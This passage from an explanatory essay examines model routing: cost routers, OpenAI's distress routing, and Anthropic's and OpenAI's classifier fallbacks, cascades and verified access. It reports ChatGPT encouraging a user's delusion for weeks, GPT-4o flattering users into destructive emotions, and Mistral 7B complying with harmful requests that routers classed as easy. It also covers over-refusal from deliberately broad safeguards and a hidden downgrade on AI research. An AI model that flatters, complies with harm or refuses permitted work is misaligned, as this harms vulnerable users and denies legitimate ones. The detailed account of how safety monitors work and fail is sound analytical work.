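Several other companies advertise savings from routing. LiteLLM and TrueFoundry sell gateways, which pass a company's requests to many models through one connection, and Ramp offers a similar service. Cursor makes a code editor with a router built in.

| Vendor | Claimed saving | Quality | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | 40% | 97% of Claude Opus 5 | 220 benchmark prompts |
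| LiteLLM | 75% | 87% of Claude Opus 5 | 8,399 queries from RouterArena |
| TrueFoundry | 69% | 98% | 550 benchmark prompts |
| TrueFoundry | 80% | Not measured | Traffic resembling real use |
| Cursor | About 60% | User satisfaction close to Claude Fable's | Online experiments with users |
| Ramp | 40% on average | Not stated | Not stated |

These savings are much larger than the 5% to 22% that Lai and colleagues found, mostly because the vendors allow some loss of quality. They report quality as a percentage of the strong model's, which makes the loss look small. LiteLLM's figure is 97% because its router passed 91.8% of the 220 prompts and Opus 5 passed 94.5%. That means the router failed 18 prompts and Opus 5 failed 12, so the router had 50% more failures. In our example, the cheap model alone keeps 87% of the strong model's quality, so a vendor could claim 87% for a router that sends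 every prompt to the cheap model.

Routing may still save more on real traffic than on benchmarks, since customers ask many easy questions. But easy questions also improve the results of sending everything to the cheap model, and none of these claims includes that baseline.

Cursor's evaluation has the most convincing design. Cursor compared its router with single models in large online experiments, partly because offline tests leave out the cost of losing the cache when a conversation switches models. But the experiments measured user satisfaction, and a programmer may be satisfied with code that later fails.

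LiteLLM's *Auto Routing Benchmark* is more useful than any of the headline figures because it includes the baselines. Three of Google's Gemini models each answered 300 prompts, and every routing policy chose from the same 900 answers. A judge from another company compared each policy's answers with the strongest model's, and a score of 50% means equal quality. For 90 of the prompts, a program also checked the answers against known correct ones.

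| Policy | Win rate against the strongest model | Correct out of 90 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always strongest | 50.0% | 82 | $9.32 |
| Semantic router | 46.8% | 82 | $3.89 |
| Rule-based router | 41.5% | 71 | $3.89 |
| Random, with the rule-based router's mix of models | 39.2% | 68 | $3.78 |
| Always cheapest | 43.7% | 81 | $0.25 |

The rule-based router, which scores prompts on features such as code and words that suggest reasoning, did not significantly beat random choice. Its score barely predicted when the cheapest model would fail (AUROC 0.52). The semantic router, which compares prompts with labelled examples, beat random choice by 7.7 points, and LiteLLM concludes that this router's decisions add value.

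That conclusion is doubtful, because the random policy followed the rule-based router in sending most prompts to the middle model, which cost 14 times as much as the cheapest one and gave worse answers. A random mix of the cheapest and strongest models would be a fairer baseline. For $3.89, it would send 40% of prompts to the strongest model, with an expected win rate of 43.7 + 0.40 × 6.3, or 46.2%. The semantic router's 46.8% is hardly better, so most of its advantage seems to have come from avoiding the middle model.

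The middle model's list price was misleading too. The strongest model's list price for output was four times as high, but the middle model wrote so many reasoning tokens that the strongest cost only 2.7 times as much to use. The cheapest model wrote no reasoning tokens, and the strongest cost 37 times as much, although list prices suggested eight times. Many companies may save more by measuring what each model costs on their own requests and dropping the poor ones than by using a router.

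A router can be useful even if it saves no money, because it can make a company less dependent on a single provider. Florian Douetteau, who runs the software company Dataiku, told Fortune (2026) that restrictions on access to Anthropic's Fable had led customers to rethink that dependence.

The shop can test its own router without relying on an outside benchmark. It can send a small random share of messages to the cheap model and another to the strong one, regardless of what the router would have chosen. Staff then grade a sample from each group and from the router's normal traffic. The scores from the first two groups give the line for random mixing, and the score from normal traffic shows whether the router is above it. In our example the router led by 4.4 points, and with 400 graded replies per group the 95% margin of error on that lead would be 4.3 points.

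## Sending sensitive conversations to a more careful model

A router that chooses models only by correctness and price doesn't account for how safely each model responds. Suppose someone writes to a chatbot, "Can you write a birthday card for my daughter? I won't be around for it." The message is short and simple, and any model can write a birthday card, so the router picks the cheapest one. The writer may be going on a business trip or thinking of suicide. A careful model would ask, but the router's choice didn't depend on how likely each model was to do so.

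### Safety differences within a pool

Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, tested three of RouteLLM's routers with GPT-4o as the strong model. The routers sent it 98% to 100% of a set of simple sums, but only 4%, 8% and 48% of openly harmful requests, where random routing would have sent about half. The other harmful requests went to Mistral 7B, which complied with every harmful request, while GPT-4o refused all the plainly worded ones. The routers had apparently learned which subjects need a strong model and classed harmful requests as easy. The birthday card request might also go to the weaker model, since one of the routers sent GPT-4o only 20% of a small set of writing tasks. The safety test used only 50 requests and models that are now old. Two commercial routers, choosing between other models, sent 10% and 69% of the harmful requests to the stronger one.

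The more capable model isn't always the safer one, either. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing*, ranked 12 open models on usefulness and on security, which covers refusing harmful requests and resisting malicious instructions. Foundation-Sec-8B came first on security and ninth on usefulness, while Qwen3.5-27B came ninth on security and fourth on usefulness. Their router therefore predicts a usefulness score U and a security score S for each model and combines them:

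quality = (1 − w)U + wS.

The weight w is the estimated probability that the message is security-sensitive. Suppose a chatty model has a U of 0.90 and an S of 0.50, and a careful model has a U of 0.80 and an S of 0.95. Ignoring cost, the careful model scores higher when w is above 0.18.

On security-sensitive queries, this router closed 72% of the gap between random choice and the oracle, compared with 39% for the best earlier router. On queries from unfamiliar sources, the figures were 47% and 20%, and three earlier routers did worse than random choice. These results are only indirect evidence of how well the router would handle people in distress, because a model that is good at refusing requests may be bad at comforting someone.

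A company could also send every message to its safest model. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, found this hard to improve on. They trained routers to pick the least harmful model for each request, from pools of up to 44, and tested them on categories of harm missing from the training data. In 82% to 91% of cases, the router chose the model with the best record in training for every request. Routing did better when the training and test requests came from the same categories. But the model with the lowest harm rate in the full pool refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model. This is a reason to send such a model only sensitive messages, if the router can recognise them.

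### OpenAI's distress routing

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) announced that ChatGPT's month-old router would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model like GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI argued that reasoning models spend longer working through the context before they answer. It had also trained them with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety guidelines, and in its tests they applied those guidelines more consistently.

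Many users learned of the switching only in late September, when some noticed that a different model was answering. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that the router decides separately for each message, that the switch is temporary, and that ChatGPT names the active model when asked (quoted in Willison, 2025). He gave the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics", which is much broader than acute distress. heise's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* noted that it was unclear how sensitive a topic had to be.

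Choosing a model for each message keeps the intrusion short, but if someone writes about despair and then asks for a birthday card, it risks sending the request for the card back to the original model. OpenAI says the router considers the conversation's context, which should make this less likely.

The policy makes sense if software can detect distress, the other model responds better, and the switch itself does no harm.

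### Detecting distress

Software can recognise at least some conversations that are going badly wrong. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed more than a million words of conversation in which ChatGPT spent nearly a month encouraging Allan Brooks's belief that the fate of the world was in his hands. OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to him. But Adler already knew this conversation was harmful, so the case can't show how often the tools would flag a harmless one.

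False alarms matter here because distress, like harmful replies, is rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.01% contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. These estimates depend on how well OpenAI can detect such messages. OpenAI acknowledges that catching a useful share of them means accepting some false alarms.

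If a detector caught 90% of messages with signs of suicidal thoughts and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, about 96% of the switches to the more careful model would be mistakes. For half of the switches to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 2,200 of the other messages.

A second check can reduce false alarms. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) describes a system in which a small classifier reads each message along with the earlier ones, and a reasoning model then checks any the classifier flags. If the reasoning model kept 95% of the real cases in our example and dismissed 95% of the false alarms, 46% of the remaining flags would be correct. The improvement would be smaller if the two models tended to misread the same messages.

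Some users complained that the router mistook warmth for distress. Lex (2025), in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, examined 48 exchanges with a chatbot that the user called Nexus. The user's chosen model answered "Distil that last reply for me", but "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me" went to a model labelled gpt-5-chat-safety. Lex concludes that the router was screening for emotional attachment, not distress. OpenAI may have intended some of that, since it also regards exclusive attachment to a chatbot as a risk. Earlier messages could also have contributed to the switch, and 48 exchanges from one critical user can't establish how often the router switched models wrongly. Still, we would expect examples like this from a detector with a broad trigger when real cases are rare.

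### Whether the other model responds better

OpenAI's September announcement gave no figures for distressed users, and the reasoning models soon lost their advantage. According to the *Model Release Notes* for 3 October, an updated version of the fast GPT-5 Instant "performs just as well" as GPT-5 Thinking on these conversations. If the user had selected Auto or a non-reasoning model, the router now sent such messages to Instant, which answers sooner. The advantage of switching therefore came from using a newly trained model instead of an older one such as GPT-4o, and no longer from reasoning.

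Later that month, OpenAI published two comparisons on deliberately difficult conversations. In one, clinicians compared the October model's responses with GPT-4o's. In the other, an automated grader measured how often the October model and its August predecessor followed OpenAI's guidelines.

| Subject | Reduction in undesired responses compared with GPT-4o (clinicians) | August GPT-5, compliant (automated) | October GPT-5, compliant (automated) |
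|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 39% | 27% | 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 42% | 50% | 97% |

The clinicians' comparison is more relevant because it covers the switch that GPT-4o users experienced. It supports the policy, but the October model was still far from perfect. If GPT-4o had given undesired responses in 40 of 100 hard conversations about suicide, the October model would have done so in about 19. The clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, which would be a kappa of only 0.42 to 0.54 if both verdicts were equally common. The automated scores are better, but they measure compliance with guidelines that OpenAI also used to train the model.

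Some evidence from outside the company supports this. A New York Times investigation from November 2025, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, reports that an MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI on an earlier study found the new model significantly better in simulated mental health crises. Transluce's tests, described earlier, also found that recent models reinforced delusions far less often than GPT-4o.

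A model may lose its advantage when it is next updated. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse on mental health tests than the October model. A company that routes people to a particular model for safety therefore has to repeat the comparison whenever it changes either model.

### Whether the switch does harm

If most switches affect people who are not in distress, even a small harm from each one adds up. Users complained most often about losing their choice of model. *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* (Nield) describes paying customers, including one who called the model menu "basically UI theater", who wanted to keep the model they had selected but could not turn the switching off.

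The loss of choice is a real drawback, but a user's preference for a model isn't good evidence that the model is safe for them. The Decoder reports that a spring 2025 update made GPT-4o so flattering that it affirmed destructive emotions, and that users attached to GPT-4o later complained that GPT-5 was cold. The switch may have been able to protect some of the people who most resented it.

Switching models could also hurt the people who need help. Someone who has just confided in a familiar chatbot may take a sudden change of tone as a rejection and stop talking. OpenAI's clinicians rated the chatbot's responses, so their ratings don't measure whether people kept talking, sought help or moved to another chatbot. Whether switching is harmless therefore remains largely untested.

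Telling users about every switch would address the complaint about secrecy, but many people would then learn that software had classified them, usually by mistake, as being in crisis. A neutral notice that another model is answering might partly avoid this problem.

Another solution is to keep the same model throughout the conversation. In the two-step system described above, once the reasoning model confirms a risk, the system gives the model that is already answering written guidance for that kind of risk. A false alarm that passes the check then changes only one reply. But the approach relies on the answering model to follow the guidance, so it may not work with the models that most need that guidance.

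### Making the default model careful

In December 2025, OpenAI ended automatic routing for free users and subscribers to its cheapest plan, so their conversations were no longer sent to a more careful model when they showed signs of distress. The Decoder reports that OpenAI defended the change by saying its new default model, GPT-5.2 Instant, was safer. On most of OpenAI's safety benchmarks, including those for mental health and emotional reliance, it scored about as well as the reasoning models or better.

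If that is right, the change removed little protection. Since October, the router had been sending distressed users of the automatic mode to Instant anyway. A careful default model also protects people whose distress a router would have missed. But this defence rests on OpenAI's own benchmarks, and an average score can hide types of conversation in which a reasoning model would still do better.

Distress routing mattered more for paying customers who chose GPT-4o, until OpenAI removed that model from ChatGPT in February 2026. GPT-4.5 and o3 were due to be removed by the end of August. As OpenAI removed the older models, there was much less reason to route people away from them.

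OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes an approach that doesn't switch models. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to connect warning signs across a conversation. For rare, serious risks, a separate model also writes short "safety summaries" that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. If the person asking for the birthday card had written about suicide the day before, a summary could alert ChatGPT to it, while a more careful model without that information might just write the card.

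In OpenAI's tests with GPT-5.5 Instant across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the underlying rates, so we don't know what share of responses remained unsafe. The summaries scored a fairly high 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, but a mistaken summary could affect several conversations, rather than the single message affected by a mistaken switch. OpenAI reduces this risk by keeping the summaries for only a limited time.

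By autumn 2026, a router had no stronger model to send free ChatGPT users to. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists GPT-5.6 Luna for both their ordinary chats and their harder questions. Paying customers choose a model and how long it thinks. The page mentions real-time checks and monitoring but not switching models when a user seems to be in crisis, so it is unclear whether OpenAI still does this for anyone.

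ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched in August 2026, also relies on settings, prompts and classifiers rather than a separate model. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. (The institute takes some funding from AI companies but says it has full editorial independence.) After the launch, ChatGPT failed to refer the user to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases that called for it. The test doesn't show whether ChatGPT failed to notice the crisis or noticed it and responded badly.

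The alerts to parents seem to have failed at detection. Testers wrote explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, but no alert arrived. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics.

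## Sending dangerous requests to a less capable model

AI companies may have a weaker model answer when a request could lead a model to help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, whereas distress routing tries to give someone a better answer. A safety classifier, a small model that checks requests and outputs for specified kinds of danger, flags the request. The company then passes it to a model that is less capable in that field, a step known as a fallback.

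Suppose a pharmacology student asks how a snake venom lowers blood pressure. The question is dual-use, meaning the answer could help someone do good or harm. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom. If the strongest model refuses, the student gets nothing. Sending the question to a weaker model instead would probably give the student an equally good explanation, and it would give a poisoner no more help than that model already offered.

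Sending dangerous requests to a weaker model works only if that model is much less useful for doing harm but nearly as useful for everything else. This becomes harder to achieve as weaker models improve. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives test results for the company's strongest model with its safeguards relaxed, and for Opus 5.5, the next model down, without safeguards. The stronger model leads by 76.3% to 67.6% on a cybersecurity test, but only by 85.1% to 82.6% on a protein design test. Falling back to Opus 5.5 would therefore reduce protein design ability only slightly. Anthropic instead gives Opus 5.5 its own biology classifiers and sends the requests they flag to the older Opus 5.

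### What happens in Claude Fable

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes the current procedure for Fable 5.2 and its two predecessors. Classifiers check every request and everything else the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations. If a user asks for a summary of a web page, text on that page can therefore trigger a switch to another model, even if the user has never seen the text.

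What happens next depends on the subject:

| Flagged subject | Model that answers |
|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity, such as writing malware | Opus 4.8 |
| Dual-use biology and chemistry, such as virology, toxicology and drug design | Opus 5 |
| Some work on building frontier language models, such as systems for training across many machines | Opus 5 |
| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | None |

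The last row concerns distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on Claude's outputs. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Anthropic planned to send flagged distillation attempts to Opus 4.8 as well. It now blocks attempts to extract the model's reasoning instead of rerouting them, perhaps because a rival could also learn from the weaker model's answers.

In Anthropic's apps, Opus answers the flagged request in the same conversation. The user sees a notice, and the reply is labeled with the model's name. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back, so one flag can affect many later answers. Switching back may not help, because the text that triggered the classifier is still in the conversation and can trigger it again. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and they can reword the request or send it to a weaker model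 themselves.

Opus has its own safeguards, so it may refuse too. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes a similar chain starting with an Opus model. Opus 5.5 passes flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, and flagged biology and frontier-model requests to Opus 5.

Developers who use Fable through the API have to set up the fallback themselves. Without it, their program receives a response marked as a refusal when a classifier flags a request. In their launch guide, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) warn that every request must include the setting. A "try again" button that builds its own request can easily leave it out. If a classifier fires halfway through an answer, Opus continues from what Fable has already written. The usage record shows the developer which model answered, but customers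 will know only if the developer tells them.

Fallbacks also make quality harder to measure. If the shop tested Fable on 1,000 questions and Opus answered 50 of them, the score would reflect both models. Bricken and colleagues advise developers to take the model's name from the usage record, not from the request. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* discloses that the company's benchmark scores for Fable 5.1 include tasks that Opus models completed after a safeguard intervened.

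A false alarm can also cost the user money. Anthropic doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests that it blocks before Fable has written anything, but it does charge for biology and frontier-model requests blocked at the same point. Its reasons are that charging disrupts coordinated attacks and that false alarms are rarest in those categories. At Fable 5.2's list price, a harmless biology request with a 100,000-token prompt would cost 80 cents if blocked, plus the price of Opus's answer.

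### The hidden limits on AI research

At launch, users could see Fable 5's cybersecurity and biology fallbacks but not its limits on AI research. The model's system card, a 319-page safety disclosure, stated that Fable would detect requests aimed at developing frontier language models and "limit effectiveness" without notifying the user. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes this as a silent downgrade to a less capable model.

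Anthropic gave separate reasons for the limits and for hiding them. It told Quiroz-Gutierrez that its terms forbid customers to build competing AI systems with Claude, and that it didn't want foreign adversaries to use Claude to optimise their own AI chips. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's argument for hiding the limits, which was that people can probe a visible safeguard to find what it misses, so making one robust takes time. A hidden safeguard can have a narrower target, which Anthropic said let it release the model sooner and with very few false alarms.

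This argument has some merit, but hiding the safeguard makes each false alarm worse. A researcher whose harmless request triggered it would see only a poor answer. She might abandon a good idea, or publish a test that made Fable look worse than it was. She also couldn't report the mistake, so nobody outside Anthropic could check whether false alarms were as rare as the company believed.

Some critics objected to the limits themselves. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that if the aim was to slow AI's self-improvement, the company with the best model should stop using it for frontier research while everyone else kept access. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category.

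Fable 5 launched on Tuesday, 9 June, and Anthropic reversed the policy the next day. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said that flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as they do in cybersecurity and biology. It kept the limits, which still apply in Fable 5.2.

### OpenAI's redirected requests

OpenAI had introduced a similar fallback four months earlier, in February 2026, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI couldn't rule out that the model was highly capable in cybersecurity, so it treated the model as if it were. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that classifiers looked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2.

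This fallback applied mainly to accounts, though OpenAI planned to move to checking individual requests in most cases. A developer whose work looked suspicious could lose access to the stronger model until she verified her identity, whereas Fable users can switch back at any time. Logs of API requests showed which model had answered, but only a test version of OpenAI's command-line program displayed a notice when the redirection began. OpenAI promised to add the notice to its other programs within days.

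OpenAI has since moved away from automatic fallback. It says that with GPT-5.6, a flagged request waits while the system runs a further check. If the answer passes, the user gets it from the model they chose; otherwise, they see "This content can't be shown". During the wait, they may be able to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster, weaker model, but OpenAI doesn't switch them without asking. If an account makes many risky requests, OpenAI may temporarily run the extra check on all its requests, including those unrelated to cybersecurity or biology.

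A delay is better than a fallback for someone with a harmless request if the second check is accurate, because they still get the stronger model's answer. If the check is wrong, they get no answer unless they choose the weaker model.

OpenAI is stricter with GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber, its specialised security models. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* states that too much suspicious activity can lead to a temporary loss of access, during which requests return an error. Businesses can label each request with an identifier for the customer behind it. Without these labels, OpenAI may suspend the whole business instead of one customer.

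### Why most flags are wrong

In the earlier examples of harmful and distressed conversations, false alarms far outnumbered real cases, and this imbalance grows as real cases become rarer. Suppose that 10 of every million requests are dangerous, and that a classifier catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

| | Requests | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 10 | 9.5 |
| Harmless | 999,990 | about 1,000 |

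Only 9.5 of about 1,010 flags are right, or 0.9%. Catching all 10 dangerous requests would raise this to just 1.0%.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that 37% of the monitor's flags on users' prompts were right, as were 24% of its flags on the model's responses. This share is called precision. The monitor caught 78% of the dangerous prompts and 89% of the dangerous responses. OpenAI measured these rates on deliberately difficult examples. Ordinary traffic contains a smaller share of dangerous requests, which lowers precision, but also fewer borderline ones, which raises it, so we can't work out from these rates how many real users OpenAI redirected by mistake.

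False alarms can also weaken security. OpenAI lists low precision among its remaining risks because reviewers who must check many harmless cases may be slow to find the malicious ones.

### Why a fallback is easier to bear than a refusal

Refusing the 1,000 harmless requests in our example would leave 1,000 people without an answer. With a fallback model, they all get one, and for most simple questions it will be about as good as the answer they wanted. A fallback therefore lets the company flag more requests.

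How many more depends on the weaker model. Suppose that refusing a harmless request costs 1 unit and that the strong model's answer to a dangerous request does 1,000 units of harm. By the threshold rule given earlier for harm judges, refusing is worthwhile if the probability p that a request is dangerous is above about 1 in 1,000. Now suppose the weaker model's answer loses a harmless user only 0.1 units and does 100 units of harm in the wrong hands. A fallback then prevents 900 units of harm, so it is worthwhile if

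900p > 0.1(1 − p),

or when p is above about 1 in 9,000. The company can redirect requests that are nine times less suspicious than those it could justify refusing. But if the weaker model's answer did 900 units of harm, the fallback would prevent only 100, and the threshold would return to about 1 in 1,000. The advantage disappears when the weaker model is nearly as dangerous as the strong one.

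In the first case, refusing is again the better choice when p exceeds about 0.9%, because the weaker model's answer still does some harm. A system should therefore send mildly suspicious requests to the weaker model and refuse highly suspicious ones. Anthropic's system can work this way, since Opus may refuse a request rerouted from Fable.

Anthropic used this freedom to set very broad classifiers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company knows are probably harmless but blocks to avoid missing dangerous ones. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. At launch, it said that under 5% of Fable sessions triggered the safeguards. If the true share was near that, nearly all of those sessions must have been harmless, and refusing them outright would have made the model much less useful.

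### A cheap check before an expensive one

A more accurate classifier would raise fewer false alarms, but running one on all traffic is expensive. A company can instead use a cascade of classifiers, like the two-step check for distress.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic developed such a system to detect requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a list of rules, in ordinary language, for what the model may and may not help with. Anthropic uses it to generate training examples for the classifiers.

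The previous generation used separate classifiers for requests and answers. Cunningham and colleagues replaced them with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. This gives it more context, but it uses 50% more compute because a larger model has to read the answers.

To cut the cost, they put a classifier about a third as expensive in front of it. The first classifier passed on about 10% of traffic to the second. If running the second classifier on everything costs 1 unit, the two stages cost about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the first stage accounts for 77% of that. Adding the first stage and using a more efficient second classifier made the system 5.4 times cheaper than the single exchange classifier. The new second classifier alone would have made it three times cheaper, so the first stage contributed less than a factor of two.

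Since the first stage now accounted for most of the cost, Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with something almost free. As a language model writes, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that represent the text so far. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of these numbers and converts it into a probability of harm:

p(harm) = σ(w · activations + b).

Training sets the weights w and the constant b. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little work. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, whereas even a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. The system averages the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger the probe.

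In the final system, the probe watches every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score combines the two:

score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

If the probe gives +2 and the classifier −3, the score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25. With a threshold of 0, the exchange would go through even though the probe scored it as harmful. Combining the two also improved accuracy because their scores were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, a kind of independence that panels of judges also need.

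| System | Cost (previous generation = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues tested the final system for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Out of every million exchanges, the probe escalated about 55,000 (5.5%), and the full system flagged 500 (0.05%) for refusal. Refusing everything the probe flagged would have produced about 110 times as many refusals. A first stage can therefore flag many harmless exchanges, as long as it rarely misses dangerous ones. Most of the refusals are probably still mistakes. If 10 exchanges in a million were dangerous and the system caught them all, 490 of the 500 refusals would be wrong.

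Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the final system uses roughly 1% of the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the original 2025 classifiers. It also reports that refusals of harmless requests fell 87% from the 2025 system, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Compared with the previous generation in the table, refusals fell by only 32%, and the two intermediate systems refused even less than the final one, so the final system's main achievement was reducing the computing needed.

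Other companies arrange the stages differently. In OpenAI's monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex, the first stage checks only whether the content concerns cybersecurity, and a reasoning model then assesses how dangerous it is. The first check is simple, but it sends all of a security engineer's ordinary work to the second stage. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a probe with two thresholds. The probe classifies clearly harmless and clearly harmful cases by itself, and a more expensive language model examines only the cases that fall between the thresholds.

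### Why professional biologists are still shut out

False alarms don't fall evenly on all users, so an overall rate of 0.1% can hide a much higher rate for some groups. Suppose that 2,000 of our million requests come from professional biologists and that half of the 1,000 false alarms are among them. The classifier then flags 25% of the biologists' requests and only 0.05% of everyone else's. If flags were independent, a biologist who made ten requests in one conversation would have a 94% chance of at least one fallback, after which the conversation stays on Opus.

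The weaker model is also a poorer substitute for these users. Anthropic says Fable 5's lead over its other models grows as tasks get longer and more complex. A patient who wants to understand a blood test loses little when Opus answers, but a team that wants a model to work on a drug design for several days may lose a lot. Anthropic reports that its own scientists did parts of their drug design work about ten times faster with Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 but with fewer safeguards.

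Better classifiers can solve only part of this problem, because many of these fallbacks are intentional. Anthropic intends to redirect requests about much of professional biology. The same experiment can serve a vaccine developer or a weapons programme, and the text of a request may not show which of them sent it.

Anthropic narrowed its biology safeguards in August 2026. At launch, Fable 5 had sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts for comments, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, fallbacks to the weaker model on biology questions fell by about 85%. Users could ask about symptoms, lab results and school biology with far fewer interruptions, and doctors got more help with clinical work. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5.

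If false alarms in our example fell by 85%, from 1,000 to 150, precision would rise from 0.9% to 6%. That would help users a great deal, though 94% of flags would still be wrong. In August Anthropic applied the 85% figure to all biology fallbacks, but in September it applied the figure to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Neither announcement gives the number of fallbacks before the change or the share of dangerous requests that the new classifier misses. Anthropic states only that the classifier still "generally" responds to harmful and dual-use research.

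At the end of June, a stricter cybersecurity classifier began to flag harmless coding and debugging more often. In September, Anthropic announced that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, would see about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards with Fable 5.1. Part of the reduction came from Anthropic's decision to let the model look for software vulnerabilities, which permitted some requests that the old classifier had flagged correctly under the old rules.

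Whether it is right to exclude biologists depends on how much Fable could help someone make a weapon, and outsiders have little evidence about that. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that Anthropic gave outside assessors a nearly final version of the model to test for several other risks, but has disclosed no independent assessment of its chemical and biological risks.

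### Verified access

If a request doesn't reveal what someone intends, a company can find out more about the person. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in their code, and who may want to repair the software or attack it. OpenAI let individuals verify their identity and let businesses request access for whole teams. Researchers who needed more permissive models could apply to an invitation-only programme.

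The number of flags on an account also tells the company something about the user. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, an ordinary user who makes 100 requests has about a 10% chance of at least one flag but only a 0.5% chance of two or more. Someone who makes ten dangerous requests will almost certainly get several. A company that acts only on repeated flags will leave most ordinary users alone. But a security professional will get repeated flags too, and verification may be her only way to keep using the strongest model.

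OpenAI's current programme has two levels. Approval for the first, Daybreak Blue, covers a particular person or service, a particular model and a particular product, and can't be transferred to others. Daybreak Red, which covers specialist models, needs separate approval. At both levels, businesses remain responsible for limiting what the model may do with their tools.

Anthropic offers vetted users Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model and price as Fable 5.2. Security teams apply through the Cyber Verification Program and life scientists through the Life Sciences Verification Program. The second program relaxes only the biology safeguards, so a biologist doesn't gain help with writing malware. The Cyber Verification Program also covers some weaker models, including Opus 5.5.

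Verifying users leads to fewer errors than classifying requests, but each error is more serious. An impostor who passes the vetting can use the model until someone notices, while a dangerous request that slips past a classifier may yield only one answer. Both companies therefore continue to monitor verified users. By default, Anthropic keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that are spread over many requests. This can be a problem for hospitals and companies with confidential data, so Anthropic is introducing a system that lets them store the data themselves. Until that system is ready, eligible security customers can use Mythos 5.2 without the 30-day storage.

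Vetting also takes time, and it favours people who work for established organisations. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, only a set of US organisations could use it, so a qualified biologist at a small foreign laboratory could not get access, however honest their intentions. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that such programmes give AI companies a new kind of power by letting them help decide which defenders get the strongest tools. A security firm that is turned down has to compete against those that were accepted, and attackers may find a capable model elsewhere.
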